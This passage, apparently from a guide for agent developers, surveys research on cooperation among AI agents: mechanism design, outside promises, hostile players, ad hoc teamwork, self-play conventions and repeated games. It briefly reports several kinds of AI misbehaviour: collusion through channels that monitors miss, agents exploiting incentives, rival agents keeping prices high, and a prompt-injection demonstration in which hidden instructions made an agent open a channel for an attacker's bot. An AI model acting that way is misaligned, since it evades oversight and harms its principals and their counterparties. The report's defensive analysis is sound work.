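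If sellers' values always lie below 0.4 and buyers' above 0.6, for example, both sides always gain by trading at a fixed price of 0.5. A fixed price can also work when only a few values are possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a case where the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each equally likely, and a price of 2 leads to trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. For standard goods whose value everyone roughly knows, a shop with fixed prices may therefore waste less than haggling. If the values are correlated, a market can in principle use one side's report to check the other's.

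Efficient rules without a subsidy also exist if traders can't refuse, but some must then trade on terms they expect to lose by. A developer should be wary of committing its principal to a venue that doesn't let it refuse. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that efficient trade is possible without such compulsion if the traders are risk-averse enough. An earlier draft of the paper also reviews work showing that trade becomes almost fully efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows. In a busy market, one agent's bid hardly moves the price, so the agent gains little by bidding low, and a frank agent costs its principal much less than in a two-party negotiation.

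### Promises from outside

A party that can't change the rules may still be able to change what the players want to do. Monderer and Tennenholtz's *K-Implementation* (2004) studies an outsider that can't forbid actions or fine anyone, but can promise to pay players depending on what they all do.

In one example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast provider gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half of what it would get there alone.

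| | Agent 2 picks fast | Agent 2 picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 picks slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The agents should use different providers, but nothing determines which of them gets the fast one. The outsider promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both pick fast, and promises agent 2 a payment of 10 if both pick slow. Agent 1 now does better with fast whatever agent 2 picks (13 instead of 4 if agent 2 picks fast, 6 instead of 2 if it picks slow). Agent 2 does better with slow whatever agent 1 picks (4 instead of 3 if agent 1 picks fast, 12 instead of 6 if it picks slow). Agent 1 therefore picks fast and agent 2 picks slow, so the outsider has steered them without having to pay either one.

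The *k* in the title is the amount the outsider actually has to pay. To secure a particular outcome, it must pay each player the most that player could gain by deviating alone. The payment is therefore zero exactly when the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, as in the example. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma isn't one, because each agent could gain 2 by defecting. The outsider would have to pay 4 in every round, which is as much as cooperation adds to the players' joint payoff. Promises can thus help agents coordinate at little cost, but they are an expensive way to overcome a social dilemma. A marketplace that can fine defectors gets the same cooperation without paying anything.

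The players also have to believe the promise, and the outsider has to be able to observe what they did. A company without a reputation could place the money with a third party that both agents trust. The outsider doesn't need to promise 10, because just over 1 for agent 1 and just over 4 for agent 2 is enough. Smaller promises are also safer. With promises of 10, two agents that share their earnings could both pick the fast provider and collect 16 between them, compared with 10 for using different providers. With the smaller promises, sharing a provider would bring them only a little over 7 or 8, depending on which one they shared.

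The zero-cost result assumes that the outsider knows the players' payoffs. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that steering for free is generally impossible when players have private information. A company dealing with strangers' agents rarely knows those agents' payoffs, so this method is likely to work mainly where the payoffs are obvious, such as when agents choose which server to use.

### The price of malice

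Tolls, fines and promises work only on players that care about their own payoffs. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) adds players that try to do as much damage as possible, regardless of their own payoffs. It compares two ratios. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in the worst equilibrium when everyone is selfish, divided by the lowest possible total cost. The *price of malice* is the selfish players' total cost when a given number of hostile players join the game, divided by their total cost when everyone is selfish.

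Their example is a grid of computers. Each owner can pay 1 for antivirus software or risk a loss of *L*. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads from neighbour to neighbour through unprotected computers. In one case, the grid has 10,000 computers in 100 columns of 100, *L* is 100, and every second column is protected. The virus reaches an unprotected computer only if it starts in the same column, a 1 in 100 chance. Each unprotected owner's expected loss is therefore 1, the same as the cost of protection, so no owner gains by switching. The total expected cost across all owners is 10,000.

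Now suppose that nine hostile computers, fewer than one in a thousand of the total, only pretend to have the software, and that there is one in each of nine successive protected columns. Each one connects the unprotected columns on either side, so ten of those columns merge into a single patch of 1,009 computers. The expected loss for every unprotected owner in the patch rises from 1 to about 10, and the total cost nearly doubles, to about 19,100.

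This calculation assumes the other owners don't know that anyone is lying. If they know and prepare for the worst, more of them may buy protection. Moscibroda and colleagues call this the fear factor, and show that when owners are very cautious, it can make the total cost lower than if nobody were hostile.

A high price of anarchy is a reason to improve incentives, for instance with taxes. When the price of malice is high, Moscibroda and colleagues see little remedy except to defend the system or keep the number of hostile players small. The designer of a network can also choose who connects to whom. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) proves that, in its model, a suitable network removes all the extra loss from leaving defence to individual owners, even when some members are hostile. The hostile members can still do harm, but no more than if one authority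 had organised the defence. A single agent in a marketplace controls only its own links, so it can refuse a connection but can't break up a dangerous cluster elsewhere.

### Better rules or better agents

Researchers disagree about how to divide effort between rules and the agents themselves. One argument for rules is that an agent that holds back from a shared resource loses out to competitors that don't. Reid and colleagues point to research on fisheries, pastures and other commons, which communities have sustained with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that grow with repeated offences. Tomašev and colleagues add that safety checks use computing power and time, so careful agents will lose customers to reckless ones unless the market makes safety visible and buyers pay extra for it. They also expect transactions between agents to be easier to inspect and regulate than the reasoning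 inside a model.

*Institutional AI* (2026) starts from the premise that a developer's written instructions don't bind a model the way an institution does, because the model may pursue a different goal in unfamiliar conditions or coordinate through channels that monitors miss. The paper compares simulated markets that give agents only a written ban on collusion with markets that also impose sanctions based on public evidence.

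In the 2026 workshop paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should test models together with the institution they will work in, since individually aligned agents can still exhaust a shared resource. Because penalties can set off cycles of retaliation, they ask for legitimate, proportionate and reversible sanctions rather than more punishment, and for a way for offenders to repair the damage. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) proposes running matched populations of agents under different institutions, which would help show how much the rules matter when the models stay the same.

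The best argument for working on the agents is that no set of rules can cover every situation. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove that when contracts can't distinguish all the situations that matter, no common mechanism can remove all of the loss. They show that *prosocial* agents, which give weight to the welfare of others as well as their own, can remove the rest.

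Suppose a contract allows a delivery agent to leave a parcel outside if nobody is home, and doesn't mention rain. Waiting for the customer costs the delivery company 1, and rain would ruin goods worth 20. A selfish agent leaves the parcel in the rain. A contract that required agents always to wait would waste 1 on every dry day. An agent that gives the customer's loss a tenth of the weight of its company's costs will wait when it rains, because a tenth of 20 is more than 1, and leave the parcel when it is dry. Someone could add a rule about rain to the contract, but not rules for circumstances nobody has thought of.

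If the agents haggling for a buyer and a seller both cared only about the joint gain, they could state their true values and make every worthwhile deal. No rules can achieve this for selfish traders without a subsidy.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to training. Developers usually train agents as though the world were a fixed source of feedback. But once many agents are in use, their actions change the world, and conduct that worked in training may no longer work. Trivedi and colleagues doubt that an agent trained this way will be cooperative, however capable it is. Their argument implies that rules alone would leave agents with a weakness that developers could address.

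Supporters of rules can answer that developers may not want prosocial agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas, and that prosocial instructions or training help when model providers and users choose to apply them. Huang and colleagues made agents prosocial by instructing them to maximise the group's welfare. Few companies would give that instruction to an agent that negotiates for them, and a counterparty can't easily check whether they have. It also matters which group the agent cares about, since rival sellers' agents that are considerate of each other can keep prices high.

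Rules have a similar weakness, because they need someone with the authority to enforce them, and even then enforcement is slow compared with how fast the agents act. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that capable agents may exploit badly chosen incentives, so a market's designers would have to keep revising the incentives.

The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Huang, Truong and Jin co-wrote both *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* and the workshop paper on institutions. Tomašev and colleagues make market design the main layer of protection but still require every agent to be individually aligned. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, the Cooperative AI Foundation hopes that research on which agent traits cause good or bad group outcomes will inform regulation as well as design.

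A developer can sensibly rely on its agent's disposition when a small sacrifice spares others a large loss, as with the parcel in the rain. But if good conduct requires a large sacrifice and selfish rivals take whatever the agent gives up, the agent's principal will eventually tell it to stop, and only enforceable rules will sustain good conduct.

### Where to take part

A developer that can't write the rules can still choose which rules its agent works under, and what the agent can do there.

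The developer's simplest choice is to keep its agent out. This makes most sense when a mistake would be irreversible and the possible gain is small, or when even a few hostile participants could do great damage. The developer gives up the benefits of trade and has to make sure that its agent really stays out. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection, through which an attacker's bot could send it messages. A fixed list of permitted connections would have stopped this.

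A developer can also enter the system but narrow the agent's scope. Reid and colleagues recommend this for routine tasks such as answering questions from a product catalogue or turning insurance claims into structured data. The agent follows a set procedure and has only the tools it needs. A counterparty can't talk it into a discount it has no means to grant, so this protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But a narrow agent can't take advantage of unexpected offers, and it will turn away some legitimate requests.

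A developer that needs a more capable agent can restrict it to venues that verify who owns each agent, hold deposits large enough to make cheating unprofitable given how often they catch cheats, and offer a cancellation period for large commitments. In such a venue, the agent can accept deals that would be reckless elsewhere. Verified ownership doesn't make a counterparty honest, however, so the developer should still limit how much the agent can lose. Good venues may also charge high fees or, like the profit-seeking broker, block many worthwhile deals.

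Where no adequate venue exists, companies can help build voluntary standards. Reid and colleagues compare the task to the history of secure websites. Let's Encrypt, a free and automated service, issued certificates that let browsers verify a site, and secure connections became nearly universal. Technical standards for agent credentials already exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Creating such a body is a public goods problem, so the work best suits large model providers and marketplaces, which benefit enough themselves to justify the cost. A small company has less reason to help found one, but it can adopt the standards early at little expense, which lets its agent prove its identity to any counterparty that checks.

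## Working with unknown partners who share the goal

An agent that joins a marketplace or a shared project has to work with whichever agents are already there. Sometimes they all share a goal. For example, the agents of a hospital, an ambulance service and a blood bank may all be trying to get a patient treated quickly, even though three different companies built them. None of them gains by cheating, but they can still fail if they wrongly predict each other's actions.

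In *ad hoc teamwork*, an agent cooperates with teammates it has never trained with or agreed conventions with, on a task to which all of them can contribute. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues defined this problem in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). They compare it to strangers in a park who see a cyclist fall and hurt himself badly. Someone should call an ambulance and someone should check his breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and they may not share a language.

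Stone and colleagues judge an agent by how well varied teams perform with it. The tester picks a task and a team that can do it to a minimum standard, then replaces a randomly chosen member with the agent. The tester then puts a rival agent in the same place, records both scores, and repeats this with many tasks and teams. The agent with the higher total is the better teammate. A delivery robot that is fastest on its own may score lower than a slower one that doesn't block the loading bay. The result holds only for the pool of teammates tested, so it matters how closely they resemble the agents in the real system.

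Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, list three assumptions behind this work: the teammates share a goal, the agent has had no chance to coordinate with them beforehand, and its developer can't change how the teammates work. Teammates may also have goals of their own that don't conflict with the shared one, as when a footballer with a bonus for scoring still wants the team to win.

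An agent can still influence a teammate it can't change. Stone and colleagues describe two agents that take turns on slot machines and try to maximize their joint winnings. One knows how well each machine pays. The other uses whichever has paid best on average so far. Suppose machine A always pays 10, but only the expert can use it. Machine B pays 16 or 0 with equal probability, and machine C always pays 4. The other agent has seen B pay nothing once and has used C ever since.

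If the expert plays B once, it gives up 2 on average. But half the time its teammate will see B yield 16 and switch to it, and the pair then gains an extra 4 per turn on average. The demonstration is worthwhile if the teammate has at least two turns left. This calculation depends on the expert knowing exactly how its teammate learns. Stone and colleagues note that the problem can become complicated once teammates adapt, and no method does well with every possible adaptive partner.

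### Recognising a partner's type

An agent usually doesn't know how a new teammate behaves. A common approach is to give the agent a list of *types*, each a rule for how a teammate might act. The agent watches the teammate, updates the probability of each type, and chooses the action that does best given those probabilities.

Suppose two robots from different makers lift crates together. In each round, each robot goes left or right, and both move at the same time. If both go left, they lift a crate worth 1. If both go right, they lift one worth 2. If they go different ways, they get nothing. The developer of one robot expects its partner to be one of three types, all equally likely. A left-leaning partner goes left with probability 0.8, an even one with probability 0.5, and a right-leaning one with probability 0.2.

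After each round, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type. It multiplies that probability by the chance that this type would have done what the partner just did, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| | At the start | After one left | After two lefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner is left-leaning | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Partner is even | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Partner is right-leaning | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
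| Expected value of going left | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Expected value of going right | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

The robot therefore goes right in the first two rounds, because the crate there is worth more, and left in the third.

Developers can get teammate types from experts, from records of past behaviour, or by training a varied set of agents. Mirsky and colleagues mention a study that took its types from programs many students had written for an assignment. In *RecBayes*, Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise teams the agent has met before, even when it sees only its immediate surroundings and not its teammates' actions. The agent then combines its best responses to the known teams, weighting each by the probability that it is working with that team. The method doesn't cover teams the agent has never met.

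A partner that fits none of the listed types can mislead the agent. Suppose the partner alternates between left and right. After 20 rounds, the robot is 98% sure that its partner is the even type, but only because that type explains ten lefts and ten rights better than the other two on the list. It therefore always goes right and averages 1 per round. A robot that noticed the pattern would match its partner every time and average 1.5.

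A partner that changes causes a different failure. If the partner goes left ten times and then always right, perhaps because its owner has updated its software, the robot keeps going left for five more rounds and gets nothing in any of them. After a hundred lefts, the robot would take more than fifty rounds to switch. A developer can reduce this delay by making the robot give less weight to old observations, but the robot will then be less certain about partners that stay the same. The developer can also have the robot check whether any type predicts the partner well, and fall back on a cautious routine if none does.

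More recent methods do without a fixed list and learn to describe a partner from its behaviour. *PADiff* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that training for the highest average reward still tends to leave an agent with only one way of cooperating. Its method preserves several, and it outperformed earlier methods by an average of 35% across three simulated environments.

### Why self-play produces private conventions

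A developer can also train an agent by trial and error, rewarding it when the team does well. The easiest partner to provide is a copy of the agent itself, and training with copies is called *self-play*. Self-play has produced superhuman players of competitive games such as chess and Go, but in cooperative tasks it often produces agents that work well only with their own copies.

Researchers have studied this mostly in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints and try to complete five stacks of cards in order, for at most 25 points. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of two copies of an agent that might learn in training that the hint "blue" means "play your first card from the left". A stranger would take the hint as information about colour. In *Guarantees for Self-Play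 in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), agents from 30 separate self-play runs on a tiny version of Hanabi settled on different conventions, and those with different conventions failed to coordinate.

*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating at the first meeting, with no time to learn about the partner. Researchers measure it with *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

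*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the 1-point levers, so each scores 1 when paired with a copy of itself. But a separately trained agent has probably settled on a different lever. If each training run settles on one of the nine at random, agents from two different runs match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would do much better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

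Hu and colleagues' method, *other-play*, changes self-play only by randomly relabelling whatever is interchangeable at the start of each practice game, separately for each copy. Each copy plays using its own labels, and the training algorithm adjusts both to raise their joint score. What one copy calls lever 3 may be lever 7 to the other, so a habit of pulling lever 3 no longer works. Both copies can still identify the 0.9 lever after relabelling, and they learn to pull it. In the experiment, other-play agents scored 0.9 with both strangers and their own copies.

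*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes a setup for the card game Hanabi in which one of the two players sees the colours randomly swapped, so a code based on particular colours is useless. The agents instead tend to signal that a card is safe to play by hinting at its number.

Other-play helped in Hanabi, but it didn't remove all private conventions. For the three-player game, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports average scores of 23.98 for teams of copies of one other-play agent, 17.36 for teams of agents from three separate training runs, and 12.18 for teams that included a program imitating human players. Cross-play between runs of one method is thus an optimistic test of how an agent will do with partners that someone else built differently.

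Other-play also depends on what the other developers do. Hu and colleagues ask which training method independent designers, such as the makers of self-driving cars that will meet on the road, should agree on. If only one of them uses other-play, its agent pulls the 0.9 lever while a self-play partner pulls another, and both get nothing. The developer also has to know which features are interchangeable, which is obvious for card colours but much less so for the fields of a business document.

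### Training with generated partners

*Fictitious co-play* prepares an agent for partners with different habits. The developer trains many teams by self-play, each from a different random start, and freezes them. A new agent then trains with partners drawn from this pool. If the lever game lasts for many rounds, the new agent learns to watch which lever its partner pulls and pull the same one. However, the pool contains only the habits that self-play produces.

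Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, instead generate partners that target the agent's weaknesses. They measure a weakness by *regret*, the difference between the best score anyone could achieve with a partner and the score the agent achieves. If an ideal colleague would serve ten dishes with a certain cook and the agent serves six, its regret is 4. The training repeats two steps:

1. Freeze the agent and train a new partner for which the agent's regret is high. Train an ideal colleague for that partner at the same time, to estimate the best possible score.
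2. Add the partner to a pool of all those generated so far, and train the agent with partners drawn at random from the pool.

Regret alone can produce partners that are bad for any team. Wang and colleagues give a small example, in which both sides receive the same payoff:

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 5 | 1 |
| **Agent plays B** | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the agent plays A half the time. With a partner that plays X, it always gets the maximum of 5, so its regret is zero. With a partner that plays Y, it averages 0.5 when it could have got 1, so its regret is 0.5. A generator that only maximises regret therefore produces the partner that plays Y, even though no agent can do well with that partner.

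Wang and colleagues counter this by also rewarding a partner for what an ideal colleague could achieve with it, weighted by *λ*. For the generator, X then scores 5*λ* and Y scores 0.5 + *λ*, so the generator selects X once *λ* exceeds 1/8. But the agent learns nothing from X, because every action does equally well. The weight has to be large enough to prevent sabotage without making partners too easy to work with. In one of the simulated kitchens, medium weights gave the best results with new partners, while in a foraging task higher weights kept improving results.

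A partner can also pass a simple test of competence yet be useless to the agent. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that gets an excellent score with a colleague that keeps its distance, but stops for good and blocks the kitchen if anyone comes too close. ROTATE therefore checks whether an ideal colleague could do well with the partner both from the start and from the situations the partner reaches with the agent. In a short game with an explicit sabotage action, a simpler method based on regret produced partners that were almost certain to sabotage in over a third of situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never did.

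Wang and colleagues tested the agents on the foraging task and on five kitchens from Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Each agent met between 9 and 13 unfamiliar partners per task. ROTATE had the highest average score on five of the six tasks. The exception was a kitchen in which each cook has everything it needs on its own side. Training with partners that tried to minimise the score worked best there, probably because the agent learned to manage alone, but that method was the worst of the alternatives to ROTATE on two tasks that require coordination. Fictitious co-play also did well, especially with partners trained much like those in its own pool.

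The researchers trained or programmed all the partners themselves, so these results don't show how the agent would perform with other companies' agents. Training also can't prevent some failures. Suppose two agents each fetch one of two objects at the same moment, and succeed only if they fetch different ones. If one possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, no single choice works with both. An agent meeting one of them for the first time therefore needs a shared rule or a way to ask which object the partner will take.

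### Teams that change

Most of these methods assume that the team stays the same during a task, but in online services agents constantly come and go. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) describes this assumption as a common limitation, since even methods that cope with unknown teammates often keep their number and types constant.

When teammates can join or leave, it is impractical to prepare a response to every possible team. Three types and one to four teammates already give 34 combinations. Mirsky and colleagues therefore recommend reasoning about each teammate separately when the agent may face a team it hasn't seen before. The agent then needs only three models of behaviour, and it can add or drop its belief about a teammate when that teammate joins or leaves. However, it has to do more calculation during the task to work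 out how the teammates' actions combine.

A developer may also control several members of a team but not all of them. Researchers call this *N-agent ad hoc teamwork*. The controlled agents can agree on conventions in advance, but they still have to adapt to the others. Suppose three agents must watch two doors, and the task fails if either door is unwatched. Each unknown partner picks a door at random. If the developer controls one agent, the team succeeds 75% of the time. If it controls two and they take different doors, the team always succeeds. But if the two are identical copies that both choose the left door, the team succeeds only 50% of the time, when the unknown partner chooses the right door. Controlling a second agent therefore helps here only if the developer assigns the two agents different roles.

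Wang and colleagues report that ROTATE also matched or beat the other methods in N-agent tests. For a company that runs several agents in a shared system, dividing their roles in advance is likely to be the easier improvement, because it doesn't require predicting how unknown agents will behave.

### The Collaboration Gap

Agents built on language models can talk to each other, so they could in principle agree on conventions when they meet. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested how well they do this. They gave two agents text maps of the same six-by-six maze, each with about half of the cells hidden, so that the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could make only one move at a time and had to agree on it first. They could communicate in any format, for up to 50 turns.

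The score is the fraction of the distance to the goal that the agents covered. If the shortest route takes eight steps and the agents get stuck two steps from the goal, they score 0.75. Another model, GPT-4.1, extracted the moves from each conversation.

Davidson and colleagues first had each of 32 models solve mazes alone. About half were nearly perfect with a complete map. When the information came as two partial maps, about a third did significantly worse. Almost all the models did even worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves, although the two copies together had the same information. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, could solve mazes alone, but two copies of it completed only 1% of them.

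Mixed pairs show how much depends on which agent speaks first:

| First to speak | Second to speak | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |

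The opening messages help explain the difference. When o3 began, it set out a coordinate system, gave its starting position and asked for the cells it couldn't see. When GPT-4.1-mini began, it explained only what the symbols on its map meant, and o3 partly imitated its style and planned a few steps at a time instead of first assembling the whole map. When two Grok 3 agents worked together, one wrote coordinates as row and column while the other read them as column and row. They didn't notice the mistake at once because the start and the goal lay on the diagonal, where both readings give the same cell.

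Two weaker models did considerably better when o3 wrote the opening message and a weaker model then took over. The later o3 joined the conversation, the less it helped. A developer can use this without controlling the partner by having its agent open with a precise statement of its units, formats, starting point and missing information. If the strongest model is too expensive to run throughout, the developer can use it for just the first message.

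The experiment may overstate how much of the gap comes from poor collaboration. Models working alone could review their solution before submitting it, whereas pairs made each move as soon as they agreed on it. The instructions also told the agents to hurry because their game was timed, which may have discouraged the careful explanations that pairs need. Some Claude Sonnet 4 pairs split up to explore the maze separately, and the grading software counted this as failure, so their score of 0.48 is probably too low.

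All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best had already nearly closed the gap on this task. Two copies of GPT-5 solved 97% of the mazes, and the failures occurred because the grading software misread their coordinates. They also did well on 8×8 and 10×10 grids, where the other strong models' scores in that test fell considerably. The weaker models' scores are weak evidence of how today's leading agents would perform.

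The difference between large and small models may last longer. Two copies of GPT-5-nano, a small model derived from GPT-5, scored 0.38. Davidson and colleagues found especially large drops in such *distilled* models, which developers train to imitate a larger one. Even if a company pays for the best model, its agent can meet partners that run on the cheapest. When GPT-5 worked with GPT-5-nano, the pair averaged 0.82 if GPT-5 spoke first and 0.73 if it spoke second.

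### When goals only partly overlap

Ad hoc teamwork research usually assumes that cooperating is always worthwhile, but an agent may meet others that are honest and pursuing different goals. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) studies agents that have to find out whether a partner shares any of their goals.

In one game, two agents move around a grid. An agent gets a reward of 1 if both agents go to the same corner and that corner is one of its goals. The centre gives a reward of only 0.2, but an agent can collect it alone. An agent has to stay at the first of these places it reaches, so it gets one attempt. It should go to a corner that is one of its goals if it believes the probability that its partner will go there too is more than 0.2. An agent that always expects cooperation gets nothing when its partner has other goals, while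 one that always goes to the centre gives up most of the possible reward when the two share a goal.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues separate the choice of a goal from the skill of reaching it. Their agent, GRILL, first learns how to pursue each goal by imitation, using records of any agent, whatever its goals. It then learns by trial and error which goal to choose with each partner. In the corner game, all the trained agents did well when the partner shared at least some of their goals. When the partner shared none, an agent trained by a standard method chose the correct place less than 30% of the time, mostly because it waited in a corner for a partner that never came.

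In a harder fruit-collecting game, GRILL chose goals that were both rewarding and achievable more than 90% of the time, and it earned more than the other methods whether the goals overlapped fully, partly or not at all. But it missed slightly more opportunities to cooperate than they did.

Each partner in these games displayed a signal of its goals, with some random error. When the signal was clear, a version of GRILL that also learned to predict the partner's actions earned only 5.5% more than the version that didn't. It earned 95% more when the signal was very noisy and 143% more when there was no signal. A developer whose agent can ask partners what they want may therefore gain little from modelling their behaviour, provided the answers are reliable. The signals in this study were never deliberately false, but a partner with opposed interests could gain by pretending to share the goal.

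## Dealing with unknown partners whose interests differ

If a partner can gain by misleading an agent, the agent's developer can start by working out how much the agent can get without trusting anyone. An agent's *guaranteed payoff*, also called its maximin value, is the most it can be sure of getting whatever the others do. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always defecting guarantees at least 1 point per round, or 100 points over 100 rounds.

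### What the guarantee costs

*Tit-for-tat* is a simple strategy that gives up a little of this guarantee. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did in the round before. These are its scores over 100 rounds, next to those of an agent that always defects:

| | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 100 | 104 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 99 | 300 |

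Tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round against a constant defector and 1 in each of the other 99. It gets 3 in every round against another tit-for-tat player, while a constant defector gets 5 in the first round against that player and 1 in each later round. Always defecting to secure the full guarantee therefore scores one point more than tit-for-tat against a constant defector, but 196 fewer against a tit-for-tat player. Even if only one partner in a hundred plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, tit-for-tat scores higher on average than always defecting.

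No partner can push tit-for-tat's score below 99, because to exploit it a second time, a partner must first cooperate while tit-for-tat is still retaliating, and tit-for-tat scores 5 in that round.

Tit-for-tat has weaknesses too. It gets 300 points from a partner that always cooperates, where a defector would get 500. A partner that knows round 100 is the last can also exploit it by cooperating until then and defecting once, for 302 points. If both sides reason this way, both will defect in round 100, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Reciprocity works best when neither side knows which round will be the last.

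### Forgiving mistakes

Suppose two tit-for-tat agents are cooperating and one payment arrives late because of a bank error. The other agent treats this as a defection and retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they continue to take turns defecting, each averaging 2.5 per round. Another error may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If both agents make random errors at the same rate, however low, they eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of moves and average 2.25.

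An agent can end such feuds by sometimes cooperating after a defection, but if it forgives too often, partners will defect on purpose. A partner that defects once gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If it then cooperates again, it gets 0 instead of 3 whenever the agent retaliates. Let *g* be the fraction of defections the agent forgives. The partner's expected loss is 3(1 − *g*), which is at least as large as its gain when *g* is at most one third.

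With these payoffs, an agent can therefore safely forgive at most about one defection in three. If each agent makes an error in 1% of its moves, two agents that forgive at this rate average a payoff of about 2.97 in the long run. The right rate depends on the payoff for exploiting a cooperator. If that payoff were 4 instead of 5, an agent could safely forgive two defections in three.

Forgiveness loses the agent more points against a constant defector. The agent gets 0 whenever it forgives, so it averages 66 points over 100 rounds instead of 99. A developer can limit the loss by having the agent stop forgiving once a partner defects too often for errors to explain.

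### Too many equilibria

Reciprocity can sustain many arrangements besides equal cooperation. According to the *folk theorem*, almost any division of the gains can be an equilibrium of a repeated game if future rounds matter enough to the players. The average payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some mixture of moves produces them, and must give each player more than it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. The players follow an agreed pattern of moves, and if one departs from it, the other holds it to its guaranteed payoff from then on. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, note that similar theorems hold for many kinds of binding commitment.

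In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, A could cooperate in two rounds out of three and defect in the third, while B always cooperates. A averages 3.67 and B averages 2. B accepts this because it would average only 1 if A defected permanently. The reverse arrangement, which favors B, is also an equilibrium.

A's developer can train its agent to play one side of an equilibrium, but cannot make B play the matching side. If both agents claim the privileged role, each treats the other's defection as a breach, and both end up with 1 per round. Even an agent trained to insist on equal cooperation fails with a partner trained to insist on more. The theorem shows which outcomes are possible, but a developer acting alone cannot choose which one occurs.

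### Why learning cannot always find the answer

An agent could instead learn from experience what works with each partner. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learning method can do this reliably with every partner that also adapts. This holds even if some simple, fixed behaviour would have worked well with that partner.

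One obstacle is that an early mistake can have permanent effects. In one example, a partner cooperates fully, giving the agent 2 per round, as long as the agent always takes action 1. If the agent ever takes action 2, the partner switches permanently to a safe move that gives the agent only 1. Another partner does the same with the actions reversed. An agent that doesn't know which partner it has met can do no better than pick an action at random and stick to it, which averages 1.5 per round with either partner.

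The main theorem excludes such unforgiving partners. It covers only partners with which any fixed action, if the agent commits to it for good, eventually earns the same average whatever happened before. The proof uses a game with *N* actions in which the agent gets 1 if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The partner knows the agent's learning method and exploits it in one of two ways:

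- If the agent eventually settles on an action, the partner moves at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. From then on it matches only the action the agent was least likely to settle on. With ten actions, the agent averages about 0.2 or less, although that one action would have earned it 1.
- If the agent never stops experimenting, the partner works out how long each trial is likely to last. It moves at random for slightly longer than that, and only then starts to match. The agent almost always gives up too early and averages about 0.1, although any action would have earned it 1 in the long run.

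Some methods settle or keep experimenting depending on chance. By combining the two responses, Loftin and Oliehoek showed that every method has a partner with which it falls short of the best fixed action by at least about ½((*N* − 2)/*N*)², where *N* is the number of actions. This bound is 0.32 with ten actions and approaches 0.5 as *N* grows.

The proof tailors the partner to the agent, so the theorem doesn't imply that the agent would fail with ordinary partners. For methods that may either settle or keep experimenting, the partner's strategy may not be computable. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable method could succeed with all computable partners of this kind.

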